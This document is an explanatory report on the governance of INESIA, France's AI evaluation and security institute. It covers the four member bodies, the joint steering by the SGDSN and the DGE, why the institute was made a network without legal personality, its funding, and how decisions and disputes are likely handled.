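# How INESIA, France's AI evaluation and security institute, is governed

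## What is INESIA, and which bodies make it up?

The Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) is France's national institute for AI evaluation and security. It brings together four existing public bodies: ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, the national research institute for computer science and applied mathematics; LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory; and PEReN, the state's centre of technical expertise for digital regulation. Two government departments steer it jointly: the Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the Prime Minister, and the Directorate-General for Enterprise (DGE), which is part of the economy ministry. INESIA has no legal structure of its own, so what it can do depends on these six bodies.

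### The announcement of 31 January 2025

Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI and digital affairs, announced INESIA on 31 January 2025. She was minister delegate to the minister for the economy, finance and industrial and digital sovereignty (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*), although LNE's launch notice (2025) calls her Secretary of State, the lower rank she had held in the previous government. Her ministry shared the lead on the institute with the Prime Minister's security department. Indiplomacy, in an article based on foreign ministry material, quotes her as hoping that a better understanding of AI models would let people use them with confidence. France 2030, the state investment programme, supports the institute.

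The government deliberately created INESIA six days before Paris opened a week of AI events, which ran from 6 to 11 February. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) lists a forum of governments, companies, researchers and civil society on 10 February, then a plenary session of heads of state and government on 11 February, with France and India as co-chairs. France could thus present the institute at the summit, although it was only ten days old.

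The French government called INESIA "a first in Europe" in *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), a document from its interministerial committee on AI. The United Kingdom had set up its own institute in November 2023, so INESIA could at best be the first in the European Union.

### What an AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks for a government. Typically its staff get access to a model, sometimes before the developer releases it, and set it tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. They also try to get round the model's safeguards and develop test methods that others can reuse. The institute usually advises, while a regulator keeps the power to forbid or fine. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two institutes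 in November 2023, around the international summit at Bletchley Park. The French debate at the time was partly about creating a stronger body. *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024), a note from the think tank Institut Montaigne, argued for a national AI authority a year before INESIA appeared.

The diplomatic push for INESIA came from the Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI, which France, the European Union and several other governments adopted in May 2024. They backed efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes and to link them in networks. The declaration did not require any country to found an institute, but it made having one the normal way to take part in joint testing. According to Campus France, the government presented INESIA as following the declaration's priorities and as France's means to "play a full role" in the international network of institutes.

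That network first met in November 2024, and France was among its founding members although it did not yet have an institute. Some accounts differ a little from this. Indiplomacy dates the network to Bletchley Park in 2023, which produced the first institutes but not the network, and LNE writes that France joined the network's ten institutes by creating INESIA. Campus France also lists Canada, South Korea, the United States, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the European Commission as participants. Indiplomacy describes a joint exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, to improve the testing of models in several languages and in cybersecurity, for which France supplied cybersecurity datasets.

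English versions of INESIA's name use either "safety" or "security", and Campus France uses both in the same article. In English, safety usually concerns harm that a system causes through error or poor design, and security concerns harm that someone inflicts on purpose. The French word *sécurité* can mean either, so a reader can't tell from the name alone whether INESIA's main concern is an unreliable medical tool or a hostile state. Its missions could cover both.

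### The stated missions

LNE lists three missions: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. To evaluate a system, a laboratory gives it a defined set of tasks, scores the results and checks whether they hold when conditions change. Securing a model means finding out how an attacker could manipulate or misuse it, and how to prevent this. Supporting regulation presumably mainly means supporting the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, since LNE's notice also mentions the Act's new demands on companies.

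None of this gives INESIA the power to license a model, compel a developer to hand one over or impose a fine. In its account of the launch, relayed by Campus France, the economy ministry describes broad scientific aims, which are to study all the effects of AI, including security, and to develop tools for its use in sensitive fields such as medicine, education, industry and information.

Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) reported that INESIA released its first outputs on 7 December 2026, just over 22 months after the institute was announced. Boursorama presented them as part of a French attempt to gain influence in AI security while lagging far behind the United States and China in building models.

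### The two coordinators

The SGDSN coordinates defence and security policy across ministries. Under articles R.\*1132-1 to R.\*1132-3 of the defence code, its head assists the Prime Minister with the Prime Minister's defence and national security responsibilities (SGDSN, 2018). The department descends from a defence council of the Third Republic, and "security" entered its name only in 2009, after a white paper the previous year. Members of the Assemblée nationale heard this history when they questioned Nicolas Roche in 2025. He had become head of the SGDSN that March, so INESIA began under his predecessor, Stéphane Bouillon.

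Much of the SGDSN's work is getting ministries to act together. It provides the secretariat of the Defence and National Security Council and chairs the commission that examines arms exports. In the SGDSN's *Rapport d'activité 2024*, Muriel Nguyen, its director for the protection and security of the state, describes the job as driving and coordinating what ministries do without taking their place. A network such as INESIA would need much the same from a coordinator.

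AI was also on the SGDSN's agenda by then. In the same report, Agnès Romatet-Espagne, the SGDSN's director for international, strategic and technological affairs, lists generative AI among the technologies her staff monitor because they could spread dangerous capabilities. She says the aim is to help control their development, not to slow it, and she also treats them as a matter of economic security. The SGDSN was already working with the economic side of government. Since June 2023 it has chaired the commission on dual-use goods (products with both civilian and military uses), and a service of the ministry in charge of industry runs the commission's secretariat. The commission examined nearly 3,000 individual licence applications in 2024.

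The SGDSN had about 1,640 civilian and military staff at the end of 2024, according to its report. This includes the staff of the bodies attached to it, 696 of whom worked at ANSSI. The Sénat's report on the 2026 budget puts the SGDSN's funds at €318 million, an increase of €23 million.

The DGE designs and carries out policy for business, industry and the digital economy, and answers to the economy minister. Insee's *Situation au répertoire SIRENE* (2025), an extract from the official register of organisations, classes it as the central service of a ministry. It is therefore part of the state and has no legal personality, so it cannot sign contracts or go to court in its own name.

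The DGE's legal basis is decree 2009-37 of 12 January 2009, which has been amended several times. The 2009 reform merged an earlier DGE with the directorates for tourism and for commerce, crafts and services. According to the minister's reply in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 43999*, the merged body's task was to promote the creation, competitiveness and growth of firms. The French government's *Décret n° 2014-1048 du 15 septembre 2014* restored the old name and adjusted the missions. The directorate still relied on the amended 2009 decree when it appointed its ethics officer in the Ministère de l'économie's *Décision du 21 décembre 2023 portant nomination du référent déontologue*. The state's open-data portal, data.gouv.fr, now describes the DGE as proposing, implementing and evaluating financial, legal and scientific measures to create a favourable environment in France.

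Both mandates are general and long predate INESIA. They give the SGDSN standing because advanced AI bears on national security, and the DGE standing because AI is an industry, but they do not specify who does what inside the institute.

### The four members

ANSSI and PEReN are *services à compétence nationale*, units of the central administration whose remit covers the whole country. Like the DGE, they have no legal personality. Inria and LNE are public establishments with legal personality, so each has its own budget, employs its own staff and signs its own contracts.

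Decree 2009-834 of 7 July 2009 created ANSSI and attached it to the head of the SGDSN. The SGDSN's organisation chart shows ANSSI among its own services, so the SGDSN, one of INESIA's coordinators, already has authority over ANSSI, one of INESIA's members. The agency defends public bodies and essential operators against cyberattacks, investigates intrusions and certifies the security of products. It handled 4,386 security events in 2024. In the SGDSN's report, ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, said the agency would continue to build expertise in AI in 2025. ANSSI also deals with the DGE outside INESIA, and its *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) places the DGE among its institutional counterparts.

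PEReN has a similar but looser tie to the other coordinator, the DGE. Decree 2020-1102 of 31 August 2020 attached it to the DGE for administrative and financial management, but placed it under the joint authority of the ministers for the economy, culture and digital affairs. Its data scientists help ministries and regulators examine how digital platforms and their algorithms behave, but PEReN cannot impose sanctions itself.

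Inria is a public scientific and technological establishment, the usual legal form for a French national research body. Decree 85-831 of 2 August 1985 gives it this status, and the ministers for research and industry supervise it jointly. Inria contributes fundamental research on how AI systems work and fail to INESIA. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the security and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. The programme, which adds to Inria's funding for this work, falls under France 2030, as INESIA does, and under Inria's separate role as the state's programme agency for digital research.

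Law 78-23 of 10 January 1978 made LNE a public industrial and commercial establishment, and the minister for industry supervises it. This status suits a body that sells tests and certification to companies. LNE has the longest record of the four members in measuring AI. In February 2025 it reported more than 15 years of experience and more than 1,500 evaluations of systems for language processing, image processing and robotics. Work going back that far must include many narrow systems that long predate today's general-purpose models, and experience in testing a speech recogniser only partly applies to testing a model that can write software or plan an attack.

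| Body | Legal status | Supervision | Main skill for INESIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | Service with national competence; no legal personality | Head of the SGDSN, under the Prime Minister | Cybersecurity, attack analysis, product certification |
| PEReN | Service with national competence; no legal personality | Ministers for the economy, culture and digital affairs; the DGE manages its administration and finances | Data science and analysis of algorithms for regulators |
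| Inria | Public scientific and technological establishment; legal personality | Ministers for research and industry | Research in computer science and applied mathematics |
| LNE | Public industrial and commercial establishment; legal personality | Minister for industry | Measurement and testing of AI systems |

On paper, the economic side has more influence. Ministers responsible for the economy or industry help supervise PEReN, Inria and LNE, while the SGDSN has authority only over ANSSI. ANSSI's large staff offsets this somewhat, but the number who work on AI evaluation is not public.

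The four also cooperated outside the new institute. For the February 2025 summit, they all contributed to ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), an analysis of the cyber risks of AI. The German and Canadian cybersecurity authorities, among others, co-signed the English version. ANSSI's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a press release issued the day after the summit, describes the agency's cybersecurity work with national and international partners as the product of several months, so that work must have started before Chappaz's announcement. The CNIL, the data protection authority, and AMIAD, the armed forces ministry's agency for AI, also took part in the risk analysis, though neither was on INESIA's launch list.

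A year later, in February 2026, the CNIL, ANSSI, PEReN and Inria invited companies, laboratories and institutions to have their models tested for memorisation, the tendency of a model to retain pieces of its training data, which may include personal information (CNIL, 2026). Applicants had until 28 March, and the organisers planned a workshop with them for 13 April. INESIA was set up to do this kind of model evaluation, and all the organisers except the CNIL are members of it.

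It is unclear whether any body has formally joined or left INESIA since its launch. INESIA has no legal structure to amend, so the coordinators could probably admit a fifth member without a decree. A partner such as the CNIL can also contribute to the work without becoming a member.

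## Why was INESIA made a network and not a new agency?

The official reason is that France already had public bodies able to test AI, and the government wanted them to follow a common plan. A network was also the easiest form to create. An independent authority would have required an act of parliament, and in January 2025 the government had neither a majority in the Assemblée nationale nor a full budget for the year. These constraints probably mattered, though officials do not seem to have cited them in public.

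### The proposals of 2024

In March 2024, the Commission de l'intelligence artificielle called for a national capacity to evaluate AI. The Prime Minister had set up this expert group six months earlier, and the economist Philippe Aghion chaired it with Anne Bouverot, who later prepared the Paris summit as the president's special envoy.

The think tank Institut Montaigne made a more definite proposal, for an authority that would mainly evaluate the performance and risks of the most advanced AI and help companies manage those risks. It thought France had fallen behind the countries that announced institutes in late 2023, so it suggested starting in 2024 with an evaluation centre that would bring existing organisations together. According to its summary of the proposal, this centre could be a precursor to the authority.

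In May 2024, the same week as the Seoul Declaration, LNE and Inria, two future members of INESIA, announced a framework agreement to set up a programme called "AI Evaluation". According to LNE's *AI* (2024), a notice on the signing, an evaluation centre would run the programme and carry out research, experiments and control activities. The partners expected its methods to help put the AI Act into practice, and wanted to involve universities, engineering schools and other research organisations.

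INESIA resembles the centre that Institut Montaigne had in mind, because it pools the skills of existing bodies. It also includes both parties to the May agreement. The difference is that the government does not appear to have promised that an authority would come after it.

### The legal forms available

The government had several options between an independent authority and a loose network. Creating an independent administrative authority, such as the CNIL, needs an act of parliament. Creating a service with national competence, such as ANSSI or PEReN, needs only a decree, but INESIA would still have been a new body with its own head and staff.

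A third possibility was a *groupement d'intérêt public*, or public interest group. Several public bodies sign a founding agreement, and once the state approves it, the group has legal personality, a director and a budget to which its members contribute. France had used this form for the Health Data Hub, the national platform for health data. *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025) lists the hub's creation among the results of the first national AI strategy. Such a group could have let INESIA hire people and sign contracts while keeping its four members intact. The government has not publicly explained why it did not choose this form. The members would first have had to negotiate their contributions and voting rights, which is hard to do quickly before a summit.

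The political situation discouraged creating a new agency, which would have been slower and more expensive to set up than a network. The Assemblée nationale had brought down Michel Barnier's government in December 2024. When Chappaz announced INESIA, François Bayrou's minority government was still working under an emergency finance law, which in principle only lets the state keep existing services running. France also had until August 2025 to designate the authorities that would enforce the AI Act, and creating an AI authority in January would have prejudged that decision.

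### The official explanation

According to Campus France, the economy ministry justified making INESIA a network by saying that its mission is to bring together the main existing national specialists. This explains why the ministry saw no need for new laboratories, but not why the four bodies should have no joint legal structure.

Fabien Le Voyer, who directs Inria's AI programme, was more explicit in *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), an Inria interview from the time of the summit. He said INESIA has no legal personality because no new entity was being created, and that it would let the members work together on a common strategy. Inria had already been working on evaluation with LNE, PEReN and ANSSI for more than a year, and had had bilateral agreements with them for several years. INESIA thus gave these ties, which mostly ran through Inria, a common direction. Le Voyer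 was speaking for Inria, which is a member and, as a research institute, has its own reasons to welcome a design that preserves its independence.

He also expected INESIA to have a wider scope than most AI safety institutes, which concentrate on the most advanced models. It would cover all the systems that the AI Act regulates and supply measures and test protocols for Articles 8 to 15, which set the requirements for high-risk systems such as software that sorts job applicants. These requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. No single member had the skills for all of this. ANSSI, for example, knows how attackers work but has much less experience than LNE in measuring whether a medical or industrial system performs reliably.

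This wide scope is the best available explanation for the two coordinators, since the government does not seem to have published a reason for the pairing. According to LNE, INESIA is meant to ensure national security in AI and to build the public trust needed for the technology's wide adoption. The first purpose falls within the SGDSN's remit and the second is closer to the DGE's. When Chappaz appeared before the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale in March 2025, its chair, Jean-Michel Jacques, similarly described cyber and AI as both civilian and military by nature, with civilian innovations feeding military ones.

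The government probably also had an administrative reason to name two coordinators. The SGDSN already had authority over ANSSI, and the DGE already managed PEReN's administration. If the government had named only one, it would have asked the other department to let a rival direct some of the work of a service attached to it.

### Was it "a first in Europe"?

Bayrou made this claim in his preface to the interministerial committee's document, where he presented INESIA as a way to create trust in AI. Even without the British institute, the claim needs qualifying. Spain, an EU country, had already chosen to build a separate agency for AI. It approved the statute of this agency, AESIA, in August 2023 and gave it legal personality, though AESIA is a supervisor and so not quite the same kind of body as INESIA. The European Commission had also set up its AI Office in 2024, which represents the European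 Union in the international network of institutes.

When Campus France listed the international network's participants at the launch, France was the only EU member state among them, so INESIA was probably the first national AI safety institute in the European Union.

### What INESIA cannot do in its own name

INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot own a computer, employ an engineer, receive a grant or sign a contract. One of the legal persons behind it has to do so instead. Inria and LNE can act in their own names. The other two members and the coordinators are part of the state, so an authorised official signs on the state's behalf.

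A developer willing to let INESIA test a model before its release will want a confidentiality agreement, but INESIA cannot sign one. Inria could sign for its own researchers, but the agreement would not automatically let them share the model with ANSSI. The parties would have to include ANSSI in the terms or sign a separate agreement with the state. If someone then leaked the model, the developer would have to bring its claim against whichever party had broken its agreement. Joint testing is still possible, but arranging these agreements takes time, and a developer may give testers only a few weeks before a release.

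The members can also avoid the problem by acting under their own names. Three of them did this with the CNIL in the memorisation tests of February 2026, so each organiser could answer for its own part.

INESIA's weakness is that no law or decree gives it staff, a budget or powers. Its lack of legal personality explains less than it might seem to. The CNIL has no legal personality either, yet it has its own staff and budget and can fine companies, and ANSSI has hundreds of employees. Both get their capacities from the laws and decrees that established them and from the money parliament votes each year.

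### Money and staff

Neither INESIA's budget nor its headcount seems to be public. LNE says France 2030 supports the institute but doesn't give an amount. The members' own figures can't be used instead, because they cover all of these bodies' work, most of which is unrelated to testing AI.

The clearest example of funding for this work is Inria's €13.5 million research programme of September 2026. INESIA could not have received this money. Inria runs the programme in its role as programme agency. Its presentation of this role, *French Program Agency for Digital Science and Technology* (2025), describes the agency's mission as developing a long-term vision for national programmes, bringing the interested parties together and coordinating with European programmes. The state entrusts Inria with managing the agency, and Le Voyer leads its AI work.

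A similar programme suggests how the money will probably be distributed. In June 2026, Inria and the government's investment secretariat, which oversees France 2030 for the Prime Minister, announced €25 million for research on reducing the environmental footprint of digital technology (Secrétariat général pour l'investissement et Inria, *France 2030 : lancement d'un programme de recherche pour un numérique écoresponsable*, 2026). The evaluation programme has a little over half that budget. If it follows the same pattern, the state will commit the funds through France 2030, and Inria will manage the programme and distribute part of the money to research teams. Le Voyer said universities and other research organisations had helped design the agency's programme, so some of them will presumably receive a share.

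Inria would then account to the state for its spending, and its supervising ministers would see the results in its accounts. The Cour des comptes, the national audit court, provides an outside check. It examined the programme agencies for the Assemblée nationale's finance committee in *Les agences de programmes* (2025). Neither the SGDSN nor the DGE needs to be part of this chain as a coordinator of INESIA.

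The programme and INESIA are nevertheless closely related. Le Voyer listed consolidating a research programme, led by Inria within the programme agency, among INESIA's missions. The programme of September 2026 fits that description and has the same name as the one that LNE and Inria planned in May 2024, so it is probably the scientific part of INESIA's work under a different name. But LaLIST's account of the launch does not mention INESIA, and no formal link has been publicly established. To change the researchers' priorities, the coordinators would probably have to persuade Inria or go through France 2030.

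It also took about 28 months to get from the agreement between LNE and Inria to the launch of the programme. Slow starts were common in French AI policy. In *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), the Cour des comptes found that the state had planned €1.1 billion for 2023–2025, a third less than it had first announced, and that only 35% of the funds had been used by 30 June 2025, which it attributed to the slow start of most of the schemes. It also found that the strategy's governance was still complex, despite some successful coordination. INESIA was only a few weeks old when the inquiry began, so these findings apply to the system it joined rather than to the institute itself.

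### How other countries built their institutes

Foreign institutes often lack legal personality too. Neither the British nor the American institute was a legal person separate from the state. The British one, called the AI Security Institute since February 2025, grew out of a government taskforce and became part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American one started inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of the Department of Commerce. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

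Each of them did have a host, however. The host employs the staff, holds the budget, can sign agreements with developers and gives outsiders a point of contact. Japan's institute is a closer comparison with INESIA, because it involves around ten ministries and agencies as well as several research bodies. But Japan placed it inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which has legal personality and provides its secretariat. INESIA has no single host for all its work, which is spread over four members and two coordinators.

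### The arguments for and against the network

The obvious argument for the French design is speed. INESIA needed no statute, building or recruitment campaign, and its members had work to present at the summit. They had contributed to the cyber risk analysis, and Le Voyer announced a public ranking of language models in French, based partly on questions from the baccalauréat, the school-leaving exam. Inria was preparing the ranking with LNE, the national AI coordination, the supercomputing body GENCI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

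Much of that work was already under way, though, so it is better evidence that the members could cooperate than of what INESIA added. Although the network was quick to announce, it was apparently slow to produce work under its own name. The British institute published its first test results in May 2024, six months after its launch, while INESIA took more than 22 months to release what Boursorama described as its first publications.

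Supporters can also point out that a new agency would have had to pay for its own management, offices and secure computers, and would have competed with Inria and ANSSI for the same few specialists. A network also keeps specialists close to related work. Someone who tests models at ANSSI, for example, can learn from colleagues who investigate real attacks. But the members still have to provide the staff time, and without a separate budget it is hard for parliament to see how much they spend. Members can also call their staff away to other work, as ANSSI understandably would after a serious cyberattack.

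The strongest criticism of the network design is that INESIA cannot hire its own testers and can only ask Inria, LNE or the state to do so. Testing frontier models requires people who do it every day, because the models and the ways of getting round their safeguards change within months. The British government could hire such people for its institute, some of them from leading AI companies. Inria's new programme partly addresses this criticism by providing dedicated money for evaluation, but research grants tend to pay for new methods and not for a permanent team that can test a model at short notice.

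INESIA's lack of powers is a weaker objection. The British and American institutes also began without the power to make developers hand over models, and relied on voluntary agreements. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which include the most advanced ones, so a French authority could not simply have taken over that role. It could have had powers over other AI systems, but France could also give those powers to existing regulators and let INESIA supply the technical expertise. Le Voyer described this arrangement when he said that INESIA would support the regulator.

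## How do the SGDSN and the DGE share the work and take decisions?

The SGDSN and the DGE lead INESIA together, but the government has said little about how. Their general mandates suggest that the SGDSN deals mainly with misuse and attacks, and the DGE with reliability, regulation and industry. Neither can give the other orders, so most decisions probably depend on the two agreeing. If they can't agree, the Prime Minister can decide.

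### What is public about the steering

Ten days after the launch, LNE (2025) wrote that the two departments lead the institute. It remains unclear who chairs the coordinators' meetings, how often they meet, who prepares the agenda, and whether either department can commit INESIA without the other.

The SGDSN may have a roadmap that covers INESIA's work. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 71* (2026), José Gonzalez, a member of the defence committee, mentioned the SGDSN's "feuille de route 2026-2027" in May 2026. He cited it as evidence of how serious cyberattacks had become and did not mention INESIA, so he may have meant a plan for the whole department.

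He was questioning Agnès Romatet-Espagne, whose directorate at the SGDSN covers technology. Neither she nor the members of parliament mentioned INESIA. Nobody mentioned it either when Nicolas Roche, the head of the SGDSN, appeared before the same committee for two hours in November 2025, although he discussed AI. The hearings were about France's defence strategy and hybrid threats (hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage or disinformation), so the omission doesn't prove that the SGDSN neglects the institute. But parliament missed two chances to ask who runs it.

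Roche did describe a process that could affect INESIA. The SGDSN had coordinated the *Revue nationale stratégique*, the government's review of threats and defence priorities, published on 14 July 2025. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 16* (2025), he said the review had a new objective for science and technology, limited to four fields: AI, quantum technology, space, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks. Each ministry had six months to write a precise roadmap for its share. The SGDSN would examine these roadmaps in early 2026 and then track their execution in an almost "notarial" way.

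The economy ministry, which includes the DGE, therefore had to tell the SGDSN by about mid-January 2026 what it would do. This gives the SGDSN a way to hold the ministry to its promises on AI. Roche did not say whether those promises include any work for INESIA.

Some of the scientific priorities probably come from Inria. LaLIST describes the research programme that Inria launched in September 2026 as a scientific roadmap for the evaluation and security of AI, wording close to INESIA's full name. If the coordinators have not set detailed research priorities, this programme may set them in practice.

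### Two earlier arrangements

The SGDSN and the DGE had led a body together before INESIA. In 2015 their heads, Louis Gautier for the SGDSN and Pascal Faure for the DGE, jointly chaired the steering group of CoFIS, a committee that brought the state together with the French security industry. The group coordinated the committee's work and combined its results. CoFIS (2015) lists the group's members, who included officials responsible for security industries and economic intelligence. The vice-chairs were the president of an industry council and the head of Business France, the agency that promotes exports and foreign investment. Romatet-Espagne, now a senior SGDSN official, was also a member while a director-general at the foreign ministry, and so has seen this kind of joint chairmanship from another ministry.

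On the commission on dual-use goods, by contrast, the SGDSN leads the discussion as chair, while the industry side prepares the files.

INESIA looks more like CoFIS, because LNE names both departments as leaders without ranking them. But CoFIS mainly had to agree on an industrial policy, while INESIA may have to decide within days whether to accept a developer's offer of access or whether to warn the public about a flaw. Joint chairs can slow such decisions if neither is allowed to act alone.

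### Who does what

No detailed official division of the work appears to be public, so the best way to infer it is to compare INESIA's three missions with what each department does elsewhere.

Securing advanced models fits the SGDSN, which is responsible for ANSSI and follows technologies that hostile states or criminals could use. Evaluating reliability and performance fits the DGE better, since companies need to know whether a product works before they buy it. Supporting regulation also fits the DGE somewhat better, because the AI Act largely governs which products may enter the European market. But the Act also includes cybersecurity requirements, for which the DGE would need ANSSI's help.

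In practice the departments' work overlaps more than this suggests. Roche told the Assemblée nationale that the SGDSN has its own economic security mission, which covers protecting French scientific, technological and industrial interests. He said this mission takes up a great deal of the department's time and that the SGDSN works closely with the DGE on it. The DGE also takes part in defence policy. In March 2025 Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, told the Assemblée nationale that the DGE, the SGDSN and ANSSI were among the administrations contributing to the defence review.

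The SGDSN's clearest advantage is its authority over ANSSI. ANSSI's chart of the organisations it works with lists the SGDSN separately and groups the DGE with other ministerial departments (ANSSI, 2026). The DGE can ask ANSSI for help but can't instruct it. If ANSSI had to choose between an INESIA test and an urgent task from the SGDSN, the SGDSN would decide.

The SGDSN does not supervise Inria, but it also has some influence there because it runs the national scheme that protects sensitive research. Under this scheme, laboratories create restricted zones and check people before letting them in. Romatet-Espagne told the Assemblée nationale that France had about 1,500 such zones, in public and private organisations, and that the authorities refused about 2% of requests. Corinne Vignon, a member of the committee, said the state had updated the scheme to cover threats from certain uses of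 AI. Another member, Arnaud Saint-Martin, complained that the zones were turning institutes such as Inria into "bunkers" and making the SGDSN almost a laboratory director.

Romatet-Espagne replied that the SGDSN does not process all access requests itself, that the procedure allows appeals, and that the scheme is not meant to obstruct international cooperation. By her account, the SGDSN's control is less direct than Saint-Martin suggested. The rules could still determine which researchers may work on an INESIA test, especially if a laboratory recruits abroad.

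The DGE has closer everyday contact with companies than the SGDSN, and it handles PEReN's administration. It also hosted the national coordinator for AI, Guillaume Avrin, who had led AI evaluation at LNE. These links probably give it more influence over which commercial systems INESIA examines and how useful the results are to the firms that build or buy those systems.

### The path of one evaluation

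The memorisation tests of February 2026 are the best-documented evaluation by INESIA's members. Neither the SGDSN nor the DGE was among the organisers, so members can evidently start an evaluation without the coordinators playing a visible role.

A more sensitive test would probably need them. Suppose a developer offers early access to a model, and the government wants to know whether the model could help someone break into a computer network. The table shows the most likely path for such a test.

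| Step | Likely course | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Request | One coordinator receives the offer and discusses it with the other | Inferred from their joint leadership |
| Choice of tester | ANSSI leads, and Inria or LNE helps to design the measurements | Inferred from the members' skills |
| Access | An official signs for the state on ANSSI's behalf; Inria or LNE signs for itself | Documented: INESIA cannot sign. Inferred: who signs in this case |
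| Testing | The members use their own staff and equipment | Documented: INESIA has none of its own |
| Review | ANSSI reports to the head of the SGDSN, who shares the results with the DGE | Documented: ANSSI's place under the SGDSN. Inferred: sharing with the DGE |
| Release | Both coordinators approve a publication in INESIA's name | Inferred |

How a request is handled would depend on its subject. If a hospital regulator wanted to know how often a diagnostic system makes mistakes, LNE would naturally lead the work, and the DGE would have more interest in coordinating it than the SGDSN, which might have little to do. A request could also come from abroad, as when France supplied cybersecurity datasets for the international network's joint testing exercise.

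The release of results is the hardest step to reconstruct, because the bodies involved handle publication differently. Inria's researchers normally publish their methods and results. LNE also works for paying clients, who usually expect confidentiality. ANSSI may want a developer to repair a flaw before anyone discloses it.

The SGDSN is responsible for protecting defence secrets, but Roche told the Assemblée nationale that the state had to become more open about threats. He cited a report on several cyberattacks of Russian origin and another by Viginum, the SGDSN's service against foreign digital interference, that detailed a Russian disinformation operation. The SGDSN is therefore willing to publish technical findings when it believes the public or companies can use them to protect themselves. However, it is easier to expose a foreign adversary than a weakness in a product that French companies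 sell or rely on.

It is unclear who gave final approval for INESIA's first publications, in December 2026. Boursorama illustrated its article about them with a photograph of Roche. This suggests that the press sees him as a public face of the institute, but it is weak evidence of who approved the publications.

### What happens when the coordinators disagree

The SGDSN cannot give other departments orders, so it usually has to persuade them. Romatet-Espagne told the Assemblée nationale that it first brings together experts from the ministries concerned to study a problem and make recommendations. Once the recommendations are approved, it calls the ministries together again, names the ones that will lead, sets deadlines and checks that they keep their promises. She called the SGDSN a "fabrique de consensus", or consensus factory, and said ministries cooperate because they see it as an arbiter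 with no ministry's interests to defend. Her colleague Yann Briand, a naval captain, said the SGDSN can bring every ministry together and force them to find the most intelligent solution possible.

This method suits INESIA less well because the SGDSN is one of the parties. It leads the institute with the DGE and has authority over ANSSI, one of the members. If the SGDSN wanted to delay an ANSSI report that the DGE wanted to publish, the DGE would have little reason to accept the SGDSN as a neutral arbiter, and someone above them both would need to decide.

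When French ministries disagree, ministers' advisers first try to reach a compromise. If they fail, the Prime Minister's office can call an interministerial meeting, whose written conclusions, known as a *bleu*, bind the ministries. The Prime Minister, who directs the government's work under Article 21 of the constitution, can also settle the matter personally. Roche described a similar arrangement for drones. The SGDSN coordinates the interministerial commission on air security, but the Prime Minister's chief of staff usually oversees its meetings. A serious dispute over INESIA would probably also reach the Prime Minister's office, although no such dispute seems to have become public.

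An issue of national security could go higher still, to the Defence and National Security Council, which the President chairs. At an Assemblée nationale hearing in the 2023–2024 session, Thomas Gassilloud, then chair of its defence committee, said the council's remit had kept growing. It now includes AI. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*, reported that the President devoted an entire meeting to the subject on 14 October 2026.

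This gives the SGDSN an advantage, since Romatet-Espagne's directorate helps prepare some of the council's meetings and the DGE has no equivalent role. But the economy minister sits on the council and can defend the DGE's position there. The council also can't replace legislation. As Loupia pointed out, companies' new security obligations still depended on a cybersecurity bill that, almost two years after the European deadline, the Assemblée nationale had not debated in full session.

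Roche told the Assemblée nationale that digital security and digital sovereignty usually go together, but that the state sometimes has to choose between buying a foreign product to protect itself quickly and waiting for a French or European one. INESIA could face this choice if the best testing software or computing service came from an American company, and each department could argue for either option. The SGDSN might want to start testing at once, or it might refuse to let a foreign supplier see the results. The DGE might favour a French supplier, or the tool that French companies already use. Roche said technical work cannot fully settle such choices, and that politicians then make the final decision.

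### The Cour des comptes on the steering of AI policy

INESIA's two coordinators joined a system that already had many participants. The Cour des comptes (2025), in the summary of its November 2025 report on the national AI strategy, said that many actors steered the strategy's first phase and interacted in complex ways. The state spent an estimated €1.3 billion on that phase, from various sources, and tracked the spending poorly. The court still credited the phase with helping to build up French AI research through centres of excellence, computing infrastructure and support for start-ups.

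The court found less clear progress on the first phase's other priorities: defence and security, the modernisation of public services, and the spread of AI through the economy. Defence and security is close to the field of the SGDSN, and the spread of AI through the economy is close to that of the DGE, the two bodies that coordinate INESIA. The court also found that the government had begun the second phase, for 2023–2025, without first evaluating its plans.

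These criticisms concern a strategy that cost far more than INESIA probably does, and they don't show that the institute is badly run. But INESIA shares some of that strategy's features. Without joint accounts, the coordinators would struggle to tell what a particular evaluation cost, or whether the institute as a whole was spending too much on one kind of risk.

The number of participants could also confuse outsiders. A company that wants the state to test its model could reasonably approach the DGE, ANSSI, LNE or Inria. A single contact point for INESIA would solve much of this problem without a new law, provided the coordinators agreed on who should run it.

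### Who acts for INESIA abroad

France joined the international network of AI safety institutes before INESIA existed, so other officials must have represented it at first. Avrin, the national coordinator, writing in ActuIA (2024), counted membership among France's strengths in trustworthy AI, alongside French successes in all five European tenders for AI testing facilities. He therefore saw membership partly as an industrial asset that helped show France was a good place to develop and test reliable AI.

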